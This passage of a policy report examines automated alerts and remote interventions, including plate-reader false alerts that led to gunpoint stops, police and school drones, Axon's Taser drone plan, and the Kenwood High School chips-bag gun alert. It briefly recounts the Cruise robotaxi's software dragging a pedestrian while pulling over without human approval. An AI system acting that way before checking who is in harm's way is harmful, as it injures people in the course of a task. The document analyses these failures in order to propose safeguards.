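WTOL's *Toledo police say investigation into K-9 use during traffic stop* reports that the police department's internal investigation led to a reprimand for Wilson because he had not checked the plate. The department found that his use of the dog was within policy, and the chief added only that a different course of action might have ended better. Upchurch sued in April 2025 and later agreed to a settlement, which da Costa's *The $7.5 Billion Death Trap* puts at $35,000.

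The department treated the missed check as carelessness and judged the force separately, based on how Upchurch behaved once officers had stopped him. That separation is awkward, because officers stopped him only because of the missed check. An innocent person has more reason than a thief to be baffled or angry when police surround the car, and if officers read that reaction as resistance, they are treating a reaction that the false alert caused as evidence against the driver.

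### Why officers act on alerts that the evidence contradicts

Automation bias explains part of this. An officer who has an alert for a stolen car expects a thief, and a mismatch of one character is easy to blame on a blurry picture. An officer in Gunnison, Colorado, did something similar shortly after midnight on 27 September 2026. The Denver Focal's *Gunnison police stop mother and teens at gunpoint* (2026) reports, based on his incident report, that the image was blurry and that one character looked like a K to him. He asked the dispatcher to run the plate, and the check found no record of a theft. He asked again with the letter O in place of a zero and got the same result.

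He then stopped the car at gunpoint with two sheriff's deputies behind him. A mother and her 15-year-old daughter were inside, driving the daughter's friend home from a school bonfire. He recognised the girl from his work at her school and lowered his weapon. The stolen plate belonged to a trailer. Three days later the department stopped responding to Flock alerts.

Trust in the machine may not fully explain what the officers did. The officer patted down the friend, a Black boy, but neither of the other two, and the mother and daughter both wonder whether race played a part. Atlanta Black Star suggests that Wilson, in Toledo, carried on because he thought he would find something to arrest Upchurch for. If so, the alert gave him an opportunity that a better camera would have removed, but the camera would not have changed his attitude. These cases are too few to show how often that happens.

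In other cases, the officers had little evidence that the alert was wrong. Police in Brookfield, Wisconsin, stopped Amber Newell at gunpoint in August 2026 because Milwaukee police had not removed a wanted-vehicle alert, according to FOX6 News' *Flock system mix-up leads to guns-drawn Brookfield traffic stop of wrong person*. A closer look at her plate would have confirmed the match. The officers cleared up the mistake with one phone call to Milwaukee, but only after they had drawn their guns.

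Flock can also search for a vehicle without its plate number, using what it calls a vehicle signature, such as make, model and colour. The Institute for Justice describes how San Diego police, looking for a red Alfa Romeo after an attempted carjacking, arrested three people in a different red Alfa Romeo that had been five miles away at the time. One of them spent nearly a month in jail. Because many cars can share a signature, a signature match needs far more supporting evidence than a plate match.

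The easiest improvement is to do the check earlier. In Plymouth, the photograph was available before anyone boxed in the Range Rover, and in Gunnison, the dispatcher had answered twice before the officer drew his gun. OnStar's procedure requires police to confirm the car before the signal goes out. Toledo's rule called for much the same check, but nothing in the process prevented an officer from skipping it.

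### When stopping is the dangerous part

Deciding what to do after detection is hardest with driverless cars, because the software must choose how to stop and there may be nobody on board to correct it. Engineers call the goal a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state in which the car is least likely to cause a crash. Usually that means pulling out of traffic.

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked hard but struck her and stopped. Its software then classified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over to the kerb, with the woman trapped underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet, at around 7 miles an hour, before stopping again. She survived with serious injuries.

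The software took the last step without any person's approval. Its response would have been sensible after the crash it had inferred, since a car with a dented door should not block a lane. The fault was choosing that response before establishing where the woman was. A human driver who had just hit somebody would have known to get out and look for them.

Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would remain stopped after certain collisions. California had by then suspended Cruise's permit to run cars without a driver. The incident complicates any rule on how a car should stop when its driver is impaired. NHTSA worries about the danger of stopping in the lane. Pulling over is the obvious alternative, but it is safe only if the car can detect what is beside, behind and underneath it.

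Stopping can be safe for one car but unsafe for a city when many cars do it at once. On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco affected about 130,000 customers and knocked out traffic lights across much of the city. Robotaxis from Waymo, a sister company of Google, stopped at intersections with their hazard lights flashing and blocked other traffic, and the company suspended its service.

Waymo's cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, and the company said they crossed more than 7,000 dead lights that day. But a car sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm what it sees. Waymo said the blackout produced so many of these requests at once that the answers came late, and the cars waited where they were.

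An invented example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose each car in a fleet of 800 asks for help once every four hours, and each answer takes a worker 30 seconds. Two people can handle the resulting 200 requests an hour. If a blackout makes 250 of the cars ask every five minutes, the centre receives 3,000 requests an hour and needs 25 people. Even if the reviewers are excellent, the wait for their answers could block the streets. The same would apply to any system that requires remote approval to disable cars, or to a centre monitoring gun alerts during a widespread false alarm.

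### Who else could send the command

Anyone who gains access to a vehicle's remote-command system can use it. In 2010 a former employee of a car dealership in Austin, Texas, used a colleague's login to disable more than 100 customers' cars and set off their horns. In 2015 two security researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, hacked a Jeep's software and cut its transmission from miles away while a reporter, who had agreed to the test, drove it on a motorway. The manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

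Mondaq cites an estimate by Consumer Watchdog, an American campaign group, that a hack of a whole fleet could kill about 3,000 people. The figure depends on assumptions about how many cars the attackers reach and when, so it illustrates the possible scale of an attack but does not measure its likelihood. Section 24220 alone does not create this danger, because a detector can work entirely inside the car. The danger arises if manufacturers connect the detector to the networks that new cars already use.

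Plate readers can be used to stop a car without touching its electronics. Anybody with access to a hotlist can enter a plate, and police in another state may then stop the driver at gunpoint. Access can also go to the wrong people. FOX6 News reports that two members of the Milwaukee police have faced criminal cases over using the city's Flock system to track people for personal reasons.

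## Drones and robots in policing, schools and private security

American police drones normally carry cameras, not weapons, so they affect people when officers act on the footage. One flew above Joel Feder in Plymouth while four police cars boxed him in. Some schools are now installing drones that can ram an attacker or spray him with pepper gel. This has revived an argument over armed machines that began in Dallas in 2016.

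### From the call to the drone overhead

In a "drone as first responder" programme, drones wait in docks, often on rooftops, and fly to emergency calls. Chula Vista, California, started the first one in 2018 and now has 46 aircraft, according to UAS Vision's *Inside Chula Vista's Drone Program* (2026).

Milwaukee's police describe a typical flight in FOX6 News' *Milwaukee 'Drone as First Responder' pilot program launched*. A sworn officer in a command centre monitors incoming calls and decides which ones get a drone. The drone climbs to 200 feet and flies straight to the address. As it gets close, the officer uses the camera to search, for example for a robbery suspect, and tells the officers driving there what the camera shows.

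Docked police drones launch, fly their route and return automatically. Many police drones can also keep the camera on a person or car once the pilot has selected it. The pilot decides whether to send the drone, whom to follow and how to interpret the video. Automated flight lets one operator handle several drones at once, as the digital rights group EFF points out, but this leaves the operator less attention for each video feed.

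A plate reader or gunshot sensor, rather than a caller, can supply a drone's destination. In Fairfax County, Virginia, a plate alert identified a car linked to felony warrants, and a drone found it in a nearby car park. Supervisors watched from a distance until the suspect returned, and officers then arrested him. With a gunshot sensor, the pilot knows only the location and that something sounded like a shot. A dock that opens on an officer's command could also open on a sensor's signal, but Milwaukee chooses to have an officer launch the drone.

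A drone can supply the independent second view that a reviewer in a monitoring centre lacks. FOX 5 DC's *Fairfax County Police launch 'Drone as First Responder' program*, citing a police news release, describes how callers in Fairfax County reported a man pointing a bow and arrow at passing cars. The drone's camera showed that he was holding a stick, and officers cancelled the call.

### How many there are, and whether they speed things up

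Federal rules normally require a drone pilot to keep the aircraft in sight, so these programmes need a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA granted 976 waivers between 2018 and April 2025, when it simplified the process. By February 2026 more than 1,000 additional agencies had one, according to EFF.

CJTTEC, an American centre that evaluates technology for the police, estimates that about 1,700 agencies use drones in some way and that only several dozen run a first-responder programme, though it adds that nobody knows the exact number. In January 2026 Milwaukee's police chief put the number of first-responder programmes at about 50. More cities have started one since, including Dallas in May, Sterling Heights, Michigan, in October and Tucson in December.

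The best-known figures on how quickly police drones respond come from Axon, the maker of the Taser, which sells drones made by the Californian company Skydio. According to CNA's *Axon invests $1.2 billion more in drone maker Skydio* (2026), Axon says the drones have cut priority response times by as much as 65 percent and arrive before officers on about 80 percent of the calls they fly to. The 65 percent figure is the best result at any agency, and Axon does not explain whether it measures the time until a drone arrives or until an officer does.

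Dallas police take close to 50 minutes on average to send an officer to a second-priority call such as a robbery, according to the Dallas Observer's *DPD debuts 'de-escalating' drone first responder, aims to shorten response times*. A drone can get there in as little as two minutes, but it cannot arrest a robber or treat his victim. Each of the city's eight drones covers a circle with a two-mile radius, about 12.6 square miles, so together they cover at most about 100 of the roughly 340 square miles of land in Dallas. The city chose the drone sites by call volume, so the drones probably reach a larger share of the calls than of the land.

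Much of the time saved comes from not sending an officer. Dallas pilots may mark a call as resolved from what they see. During a six-month trial of 3,000 flights in Los Angeles, drones handled 10 percent of calls without an officer attending, and another department cleared 41 percent of 1,200 incidents this way, according to NationGraph's *A Police Drone Can Reach a 911 Call in 64 Seconds* (2026), a company's news page. Neither figure shows how often the pilot was wrong. A camera at 200 feet cannot pick up an argument indoors, and a call that needed an officer is still logged as a success if the pilot closes it.

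San Francisco's police credit drones with assisting in more than 1,000 arrests since April 2024, but they don't estimate how many of those arrests officers would have made anyway. The increase in flights is better documented. The department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy 2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists about 1,122 deployments, including training, from January to August 2025, or 140 a month. *A look at SFPD's new drone program* (Melendez and Myers, 2026) uses flight logs to show that there were more than 600 a month by May 2026.

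### Campus Guardian Angel

Campus Guardian Angel is a school security system from Mithril Defense, a company in Austin, Texas. Justin Marston, a British entrepreneur, and Bill King, a former Navy SEAL, founded it in 2023 after Marston watched videos of small Ukrainian drones attacking Russian soldiers.

The drones weigh about two pounds each and sit in charging boxes around the school. When a staff member presses a panic button or uses an app, pilots in Austin launch the nearest ones, usually three together. The pilots include military veterans and competitive drone racers, some as young as 18. They navigate using the drones' cameras, the school's own cameras and a 3-D map of the building that the company makes in advance with the software behind the video game *Fortnite*. Jacobs reports in *Florida school to deploy security drones designed to stop school shooters mid-attack* that a battery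 lasts 10 to 15 minutes.

If an attacker is walking down a corridor with a gun, a pilot can talk to him through the drone's two-way radio. If he is shooting people, the pilots go straight to ramming him or spraying him with pepper gel, the company's director of tactical operations said in Geo News' *Drones to fight school shooters?* (2026). The drones also have sirens and strobe lights. King says that AI does not operate the drones, and that people find this reassuring.

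A human employee of a private company, about 1,000 miles from Florida, takes the last step. Marston says his company will ask local police for permission to use force, but won't wait for an answer in an emergency.

Florida is paying $557,000 for a pilot at three schools, one each in Volusia, Broward and Leon counties. Georgia set aside $550,000 for five schools, but one of those selected, Forsyth Central High School, declined to take part, according to The Current (2026). Schools in Colorado and Texas have raised their own funds for planned installations, without state money. The service costs about $8 per pupil per month, or about $163,000 a year for the 1,700 pupils of Deltona High School in Volusia County. King wants the drones in every American school, which at that price would cost about $4.7 billion a year for public schools alone.

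In autumn 2026, Deltona became the first school to use the system. At least five other participating schools did not yet have it running in October, according to Police1's *Could drones stop a school shooter?* (2026). A spokesperson for Broward's schools said the district had not evaluated, endorsed or authorised any specific drone capability, including pepper spray.

### What the school trials can show

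Nobody has used the drones in a real shooting. The evidence comes from drills with police and from demonstrations, of which there had been 25 by March 2026. Hartman (2026) reports in *Photos* that drones at Champion High School in Boerne, Texas, flew indoors at up to 50 miles an hour and knocked over a punching dummy. In an October demonstration, two drones circled a dummy, as they would to distract a shooter, before an officer entered the room. Deputies in Volusia County have also practised talking to the pilots. These exercises show that pilots can find and hit a target in a building they have mapped, but not whether they could do so when a shooter runs, shoots back or hides among pupils.

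The state pilots won't settle the question either. A Washington Post count, cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), gives 435 school shootings since 1999, or about 16 a year. With roughly 100,000 public schools, that is one shooting per 6,250 schools a year, so a group of eight schools would have one every 800 years or so on average. Even at five times the usual risk, the average interval would be more than 150 years. The pilots can measure accidental launches, failed batteries and how long a drone takes to cross a crowded building. Florida and Georgia would learn more by publishing those figures than by reporting that no attacks occurred.

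The company aims to launch a drone within five seconds of an alert, reach the attacker within 15 and incapacitate him within 60. The shooting at Antioch High School lasted 17 seconds, so even a drone launched at the first shot would have arrived as the shooting ended. Drones would have more time to intervene in longer attacks, such as the one in Uvalde, where police took 77 minutes to confront the gunman.

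A lockdown may hinder the drones, because it closes as many doors as possible and Marston says they cannot break through doors or certain types of window. Deltona planned to install 39 drones throughout the building, which makes it more likely that one is already on the same side of a closed door as the gunman, but a drone in the corridor cannot help a class that is locked in with him.

### Dallas, 2016

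On 7 July 2016 a gunman killed five police officers at a protest in Dallas, then held out in a college building. After hours of failed negotiation, officers attached about a pound of explosive to a bomb-disposal robot, drove it close to him by remote control and detonated the explosive, killing him. This was the first known case of American police killing someone with a robot. A grand jury later declined to charge the officers.

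In Dallas, people identified the gunman, steered the robot and set off the charge, and no software made any of the decisions. The case became a precedent because it showed that a police force could turn an ordinary tool into a weapon in a single night, without a policy that allowed or forbade it. The city's first-responder drones, which started flying on 21 May 2026, carry thermal cameras and loudspeakers, according to Police1's *Dallas police, fire departments partner on new emergency drone program* (2026).

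### Axon's Taser drone

In 2021 Axon told its AI Ethics Board, a panel of outside advisers, that it planned a Taser that could be fitted to a drone or robot. The board spent more than a year on the narrowest use it could defend, police using the drone where they might otherwise fire a gun. Former board members describe the work in *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023).

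The board designed a trial with strict safeguards. A supervisor would have to unlock the weapon before each use. Operators would have to be at the scene, and to see both the drone and the suspect unless doing so endangered them. Nobody could give the drone a standing order, such as to fire at anyone holding a gun. The board then voted eight to four against even that trial. The four in favor thought the safeguards were good enough, given that American police shoot and kill more than 1,000 people a year. The eight against doubted that about 18,000 police agencies of very uneven quality would follow the rules, or that courts would punish those that did not.

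On 2 June 2022, days after the Uvalde shooting, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced Taser drones for schools. Axon's AI ethics board had never evaluated that use, and nine of its 12 members resigned on 6 June. They wrote in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) that the drone had "no realistic chance of solving the mass shooting problem". Axon paused the project the same day they resigned.

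Axon remained interested after the pause. In September 2022 it set up a new advisory council, led by one of its own executive vice presidents. In 2023 it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of small tactical drones and ground robots, some of which could already make a noise as loud as a rifle to disorient people. Axon told The Markup that it was still exploring the Taser drone but had nothing for sale (*Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, 2023). By 2025 it was offering Sky-Hero machines with optional strobes and distraction lights, according to DroneLife (2025). Its latest purchase, in November 2026, will raise its stake in Skydio to about 37 percent.

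Mithril's system has much in common with the school plan that made the board resign, including drones stored in the building and remote pilots who use the school's cameras. It would also fail the board's requirement that operators be on the scene.

### San Francisco's two votes

A California law required San Francisco's police to write down how they use military-style equipment, including 17 ground robots. Aaron Peskin, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, tried to add a sentence forbidding the use of robots for force against people. Mission Local (2022) reports that police replaced it with a clause allowing them to use robots for deadly force as a last resort.

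The supervisors approved the policy by eight votes to three on 29 November 2022. Police said they had no plans to put guns on robots, but they wanted the option of using a robot to deliver an explosive charge, as in Dallas, on the authority of one of three senior commanders. Hillary Ronen, who opposed the policy, argued that robots create a "false distance that makes killing the individual easier", as quoted in Axios' *New ordinance lets police robots use lethal force* (2022).

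After a week of protest, the supervisors reversed their decision on 6 December. They temporarily banned deadly force by robots and sent the question back to a committee. The Associated Press report in Fortune (2022) calls the vote unanimous, while ACLU of Northern California's *Lessons from San Francisco's Killer Robot Debate* reports a vote of eight to three.

The police department's current *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy* still bans using robots for deadly force. In 2025 officers used small throwable robots seven times, to find suspects during raids and searches, and reported no injuries. Drones are the bigger change. Voters cleared the way for them in March 2024, and the department now lists 98. Its draft order, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operations* (2026), would forbid their use "as a force option". This is stricter than the robot policy, which bans only deadly force. But the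 order would also let drones fly in any situation to which police could send an officer, and let pilots close calls by themselves.

### What is technically hard

**Finding one person in a crowd.** A camera 100 metres from a crowd, with a 70-degree field of view and a picture 3,840 pixels wide, covers a width of 140 metres (2 × 100 × tan 35°). That gives 27 pixels per metre, or about four across a face. Zooming in tenfold gives 44 pixels across a face, perhaps enough to compare with a photograph, but the picture is then only 14 metres wide. Following a person by clothes and movement needs less detail, though the software can switch to somebody else when two people cross behind a tree. If a matching system wrongly flags one face in 1,000, searching a crowd of 5,000 for one wanted man produces about five false matches.

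Indoors, distances are short and it is hard to tell one armed person from another. A Florida school may have a uniformed deputy, a plain-clothes officer and trained staff who carry guns under a state programme. A drone pilot who has seen the building only on a map has seconds to work out which armed person is the attacker.

**Stopping someone from the air.** A Taser has to hit a person with two barbed probes. Axon's Taser 7 had a maximum range of 25 feet and usually needed to be closer. Wind can throw off a drone's aim, and body armour, which mass shooters often wear, can stop the probes from working. Pepper gel has to reach the eyes, and a blinded gunman can still shoot.

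A drone that rams someone does not need to reach their eyes or get through their clothing. A two-pound drone at 60 miles an hour carries about 330 joules, nearly three times the energy of a baseball pitched at 90. An impact like that could knock a person down, or fracture the skull of a pupil who runs into the drone's path. Marston acknowledges that the drones could injure bystanders.

Police drones in the city of Warren carry an ordinary radio antenna and a cellular modem as backup, according to WVPE's *Warren's police and fire departments launch drone first-responder program* (2026). A drone that loses both connections can hover, land or fly home, which is acceptable if it only carries a camera. In a school, steel and concrete weaken signals, and hundreds of people may be on their phones at once. Delay is also a problem, because if a fifth of a second passes between the camera recording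 a door opening and the pilot's command arriving, a drone flying at 60 miles an hour has travelled almost 18 feet. Onboard software could finish the manoeuvre without the pilot, but if the manoeuvre is an attack, a machine would then take the last step, which the Axon board unanimously ruled out.

### The supporters' case

Speed is the strongest argument for unarmed drones, and even sceptics rarely deny that a drone can outpace a patrol car in traffic. Supporters also argue that machines can take risks in place of officers. Jacobs quotes Mithril's chief pilot, Christian Van Sloun, as saying his drones can go round every corner first because "we don't care if we get shot".

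The claim that drones would prevent police shootings is much weaker. Axon looked at a Washington Post database of fatal police shootings and estimated that officers could likely have used a drone with a less-lethal weapon, one meant to subdue people without killing them, in 57 percent of the cases. Axon did not share the analysis when The Markup asked for it. Drones would have saved lives in all of those cases only if one had been there each time and had worked.

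Unarmed drones may be a simpler way to prevent some shootings, by showing officers, for example, that a suspected bow is a stick. The evidence for this is a handful of cases chosen by police departments. A fair test would compare how often officers draw their guns on similar calls with and without a drone.

### The critics' case

Critics expect remote force to become routine. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union, whom Jacobs also quotes, warns that force which carries no risk to the user and needs only a desk is "going to be overused". Friedman and colleagues summarise three studies of hand-held Tasers, which provide the closest evidence. In Chicago, officers who received Tasers used force 10 percent more often overall and did not fire their guns less. The rate fell after Axon changed its training materials in 2012. In a British study, the presence of officers with Tasers raised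 the use of force by 23 percent, although the more aggressive officers may have signed up for Tasers first. In a Las Vegas study, by contrast, officers chose the Taser over more severe force, but this was in a training exercise where nobody was in danger.

On this evidence, police use Tasers in place of talking at least as often as in place of guns. A drone that puts no officer at risk would seem to make them more likely to use force instead of talking.

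Police drones are already used for surveillance. EFF cites an analysis of Chula Vista's flights which found that drones often went to low-risk calls, such as loud music or reports about homeless people. Flock has equipped its drones to read license plates, so plate-reader errors can now occur in places patrol cars cannot reach. Footage leaked from San Francisco's police in 2026 showed drones watching people for minutes without their knowledge. San Francisco Bay View's *Leaked SFPD drone feeds expose a widening surveillance dragnet in San Francisco* (2026) contrasts this routine monitoring with the department's statement that drones are for active investigations, pursuits and critical incidents. Warren's police, however, promise to fly drones only in response to calls for service and not to use facial recognition.

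The last objection concerns mistakes made when force is used remotely. EFF asks what happens if a school gunman fires at a small moving drone while pupils are fleeing behind it. The former Axon board members also warned that people on a screen may come to seem less human to those deciding whether to hurt them.

Distance could also make operators more careful. American courts judge police force partly by the danger the officer faced, and a remote pilot faces none, so Friedman and colleagues suggest that departments may need to rewrite their rules on when force is justified. A pilot in no danger can wait, as the supervisors in Fairfax County did until their suspect walked back to his car. Mithril's pilots, however, would have less than a minute, with children in the corridor.

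## Cancelling and undoing an intervention

An operator can usually recall a drone or release an electric lock from a console, but nobody can recall an alert once people have passed it on by phone. At Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, armed police arrived 17 minutes after the officials in charge had cancelled the alert.

### Kenwood High School, 20 October 2025

That Monday evening, Taki Allen, 16, and three friends were waiting outside the school for a ride home after football practice, eating Doritos from their coach.

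Baltimore County Public Schools' safety staff received an alert from Omnilert at 7:04 p.m., according to the district's *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). Omnilert's own reviewer had already accepted the picture as a possible gun.

Between 7:05 and 7:06, three officials reviewed and cancelled the alert: the district's executive director of school safety, a safety manager and the police department's school safety liaison. Nobody took any further action in the Omnilert system. Allen and his friends sued in November 2026. They allege that the officials recognised a bag of crisps and that the system automatically told the alert's original recipients it had been cancelled, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*.

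At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer who works at the school. Because school was over for the day, the officer called the local precinct. The students allege that the principal sent him a screenshot of Allen, that he forwarded it to the police, and that officers set off at 7:21.

The first officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon". The students allege that eight officers from at least six cars ran towards them, several with guns drawn, then made all four kneel, handcuffed them and searched them. WMAR-2 News reports that body-camera footage shows officers handcuffing and searching the students. The officers found no gun. About three minutes after stopping the group, they noticed a Doritos bag in a bin, according to PC Gamer's *Multiple police cars showed up to a school*. The students also allege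 that one officer told them, "thanks for not running away, that would have been a real problem."

CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag* puts the cancellation after the search, but the district's timeline and the lawsuit both put it well before the police arrived. People took every step after the alert.

### What the Inspector General found

Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated the system after receiving complaints and published the findings in November 2025. According to the report, as quoted by The Banner, the principal missed the cancellation after she opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the picture. The investigators found that zooming in on a phone could cause a user to overlook the text message about the cancellation.

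The principal told them that she noticed it only after watching the video, trying to contact the safety staff and speaking to police, who said they had already cleared the grounds. If she tried the safety staff before contacting the school officer, as the order of her account suggests, one answered call would have prevented the police response.

The students' lawyer describes her actions differently, saying that she overrode the cancellation. That would mean she knew about it, but according to the inspector general she did not. The remedy depends on which account is right, because a clearer display helps someone who missed a cancellation, while stopping someone who disagrees with it requires a rule about who may reopen an alert.

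The district itself was unsure of its protocol. Its spokesperson first said the principal had followed it, then said a few days after the incident that administrators are expected to work directly with the central security staff, according to The Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*.

Fifteen people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. The district held only a few meetings about the alert system and gave no individual training. UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, summarising an Ars Technica article, reports that the inspector general found the principal had received no Omnilert training, although investigators were also told that principals had attended sessions before the system went live.

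According to the same summary, she wrote to the school officer that the object "might not" be a weapon. If so, her doubt was lost between that message and the report that the first patrol car responded to.

The inspector general also warned that the school system loses control over alert notifications once the police are involved, WMAR-2 News reports. The inspector general recommended reconsidering how many people receive alerts, having everyone use the Omnilert app instead of text messages, and training school executives and police twice a year. The district accepted the recommendations and said it had retrained administrators and police in November.

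These changes make a principal less likely to overlook a cancellation. As the press describes them, though, they don't require a dispatcher to check whether an alert is still active before sending officers. Such a check could have stopped the response at 7:17 despite the principal's mistake.

Investigators found no evidence of racial bias in the software, which analyzes objects and reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand. Allen's grandfather asks whether the principal would have called the police about white students. The finding about the software doesn't settle that question, which is about the principal's decision.

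### Why a cancellation reaches fewer people than the alert

An alert spreads because each person who receives it has a reason to pass it on. People feel no such urgency about a cancellation, which usually goes only to those on the original list. At Kenwood the school officer, the precinct and the patrol officers acted on copies of the alert. Omnilert says that everyone who received the alert was notified when staff cancelled it. Even if that is right, the notice did not stop the copy the principal sent, because a screenshot still shows the suspected gun after the alert is cancelled.

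The company told CBS News at the time that the event was "marked as resolved in our system" within moments and that its involvement ended there (*A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*). Marking the event as resolved did not reach people who had learned of the alert by other means.

A longer list of recipients also makes it more likely that someone will miss a cancellation. If each recipient independently has a 5 percent chance of missing it, at least one of 15 recipients will do so in 54 percent of cancelled alerts (1 − 0.95^15). With five recipients, the figure is 23 percent. Nearly everyone who misses a cancellation will do nothing, but Baltimore County's staff received thousands of alerts in two years, and a single phone call is enough to send the police.

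Public warning systems have had the same problem without AI. In January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly warned the whole state of an incoming missile. Staff cancelled the warning about five minutes later, which stopped it from reaching more phones but did not notify people who had already received it. Those people received a correction 38 minutes after the warning.

On 9 January 2025 Los Angeles County sent an evacuation warning meant for a small area near Calabasas to a region of 10 million people. Some recipients were 40 miles from the evacuation area. A congressman's investigation blamed a technical flaw at the software company Genasys and found that overloaded phone networks caused the repeat alerts that followed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report on false alerts sent during L.A. fires calls for more regulation* (2025).

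### What a cancellation procedure needs

The first requirement is that only one named authority, such as a security desk that always answers its telephone, should be able to cancel or reopen an alert. After the lawsuit, Omnilert said that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". This is a good default, but it should only bar people from acting again on the old picture. Anyone must still be able to raise a new alarm, for example a teacher who then sees a gun in the corridor.

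The cancellation also has to reach everyone the alert reached, including people who received a forwarded copy. Since no sender can track every copy, it is more reliable to make people check before they act. The FBI does this with its national database of wanted people and stolen property. An officer who gets a match must ask the agency that entered the record whether it is still valid, and the agency has ten minutes to answer an urgent request. A Baltimore County dispatcher with a similar duty would have called the district's safety office and learned that the alert had been cancelled.

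Confirmation works less well when the record is wrong. Normally only the agency that entered a record can correct it, so police who discover an error during a stop can release the driver but not fix the entry. The faulty plate record behind the Minnesota stop was still causing trouble more than two weeks later. An officer who finds an error should have to report it to the agency responsible, which should have a deadline for correcting or suspending the record.

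Alerts and restraints should also expire. The Kenwood alert was 13 minutes old when the principal reported it and 19 minutes old when the police arrived. If alerts lapsed after ten minutes unless the security desk renewed them, she would have had to ask for a fresh check. A gunman seen 13 minutes ago may still be in the building, so someone should check the cameras again when an alert expires. A car that a lender has disabled should likewise start again after a fixed period unless an employee has looked at the account and renewed the block.

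A door lockdown should not expire automatically during an attack, because the person who should renew it may be hiding or wounded. Someone has to choose in advance what each device should do if communication fails, and the safe choice differs between devices. A classroom door can stay locked from the corridor because people inside can still leave. A parked car bought on credit should still start, since the lender can pursue the debt later. Police who cannot reach the school should treat the alert as unconfirmed, approaching carefully, watching from cover and talking before they point guns.

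In Uvalde, the principal struggled to start a lockdown on the school's alert app, and a Texas legislative committee concluded that poor Wi-Fi had probably delayed the alert, according to ABC News' *Uvalde school's alert system hampered by poor Wi-Fi and desensitized staff*. A system that depends on one network needs a second way to send alerts, such as loudspeakers.

People affected by an intervention need a way to object. During a police stop, officers need to tell the suspect at once what the suspicion is and look at the picture together before using handcuffs. Police did show Allen the image, and he told The Banner that it looked like "a bag of chips". A borrower whose car will not start needs to be able to phone an employee who can restart it. Some consequences outlast the event, so people also need to be able to object afterwards. The students say rumours spread through the school that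 they had been armed, which the district could have countered by announcing plainly what the mistake was.

The last requirement is a record of what each person saw and did. At Uvalde the alert company, Raptor Technologies, disputed that the lockdown alert had failed. Its logs recorded the alert at 11:32 a.m., one minute before the gunman entered, and it complained that the committee had never asked for its data. But a log of sent messages does not show who read them. Omnilert may be right that it notified everyone, and the principal may still not have noticed. A useful record would show when each person opened the alert and acknowledged the cancellation. It would also include phone calls and screenshots, which at Kenwood were outside the alert system.

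### How far each act can be undone

Even a perfect cancellation restores only part of what an intervention takes away. The table ranks five outcomes from easiest to hardest to undo, with proposals for what should come before each.

| Act or outcome | What cancelling restores | What remains | What should come first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked door | Entry, within seconds | A few minutes of fear, or someone left outside | A plausible alert, with a person checking it while the door is locked |
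| Car that will not start | Use of the car, after a second signal | A missed shift or hospital visit | A checked record, a warning, and an employee the driver can reach |
| Arrest at gunpoint | Freedom, after minutes or hours | Lasting fear, and the risk that somebody fires | Confirmation that the alert is still active, and evidence from another source |
| Injury | Nothing, though treatment may help | Pain or disability | A person who can see that someone is in immediate danger |
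| Death | Nothing | The whole loss | The same, with no lesser means of stopping the danger |

The rule from the section on thresholds, p > C1 / (C1 + C2), gives this ranking a numerical form. C1, the harm of acting on a false alarm, has two parts:

C1 = h × t + K

Here h is the harm per minute, t is the number of minutes until the cancellation takes effect, and K is the harm that remains afterwards. Better cancellation reduces t but does not change K.

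In the earlier example, a needless ten-minute lockdown caused 1 unit of harm, and locking the doors against a real gun had a benefit of 99 units. If K is close to zero for a lockdown and a reviewer ends it after two minutes, C1 falls to 0.2 and the threshold falls from 1 percent to 0.2 percent. Sending armed officers had a C1 of 100 and a threshold of 25 percent. Suppose 95 units of that harm are lasting and 5 come from ten minutes of detention. Ending the detention after two minutes reduces C1 only to 96 and the threshold only to 24 percent. Quick cancellation can therefore justify locking doors on weak evidence, but it barely reduces the evidence needed to send armed officers.

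Kenwood fits this pattern. The boys were free again the same evening, but by November 2025 Allen was in therapy and avoided the benches where he had been sitting, according to his grandfather. WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response*, a story from Baltimore station WBAL, quotes the students' lawyer as calling them "incredibly lucky" that nobody was shot. A shooting is unlikely in any single stop, but it would be so much worse than the detention that it accounts for most of K.

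A weakness of reversibility as a standard is that an act that is easy to undo is also easy to repeat, as USASF's borrowers found. An agency that checks only whether each act can be undone will miss the total harm, so it should also count how many acts it has to undo.

### When delay costs lives

Vendors and many school officials would object that the table covers only one kind of permanent harm. If a check takes two minutes and the gun is real, someone may die in that time.

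The Uvalde school shooting, in which a gunman killed 21 people, supports the use of fast locks but provides little evidence about fast arrests. The legislature's committee wrote that if the alert had reached more teachers sooner, more could probably have been done to protect them and their students. David Riedman, who maintains a database of school shootings, sees less need for faster alerts. "I've never seen a school shooting where there was a lack of notification," he told Ars Technica, as quoted in Futurism's *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble*. The two views are compatible if Riedman means that somebody always learns of the shooting and calls for help. In Uvalde the police knew about the gunman long before they confronted him, while teachers who might have locked a door got the news late or not at all.

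The cost of delay can go into the calculation as well. Let c be the share of false alarms that a two-minute check catches, and L the additional harm that a two-minute delay allows when the threat is real. Checking first is better than acting at once if:

(1 − p) × c × C1 > p × L

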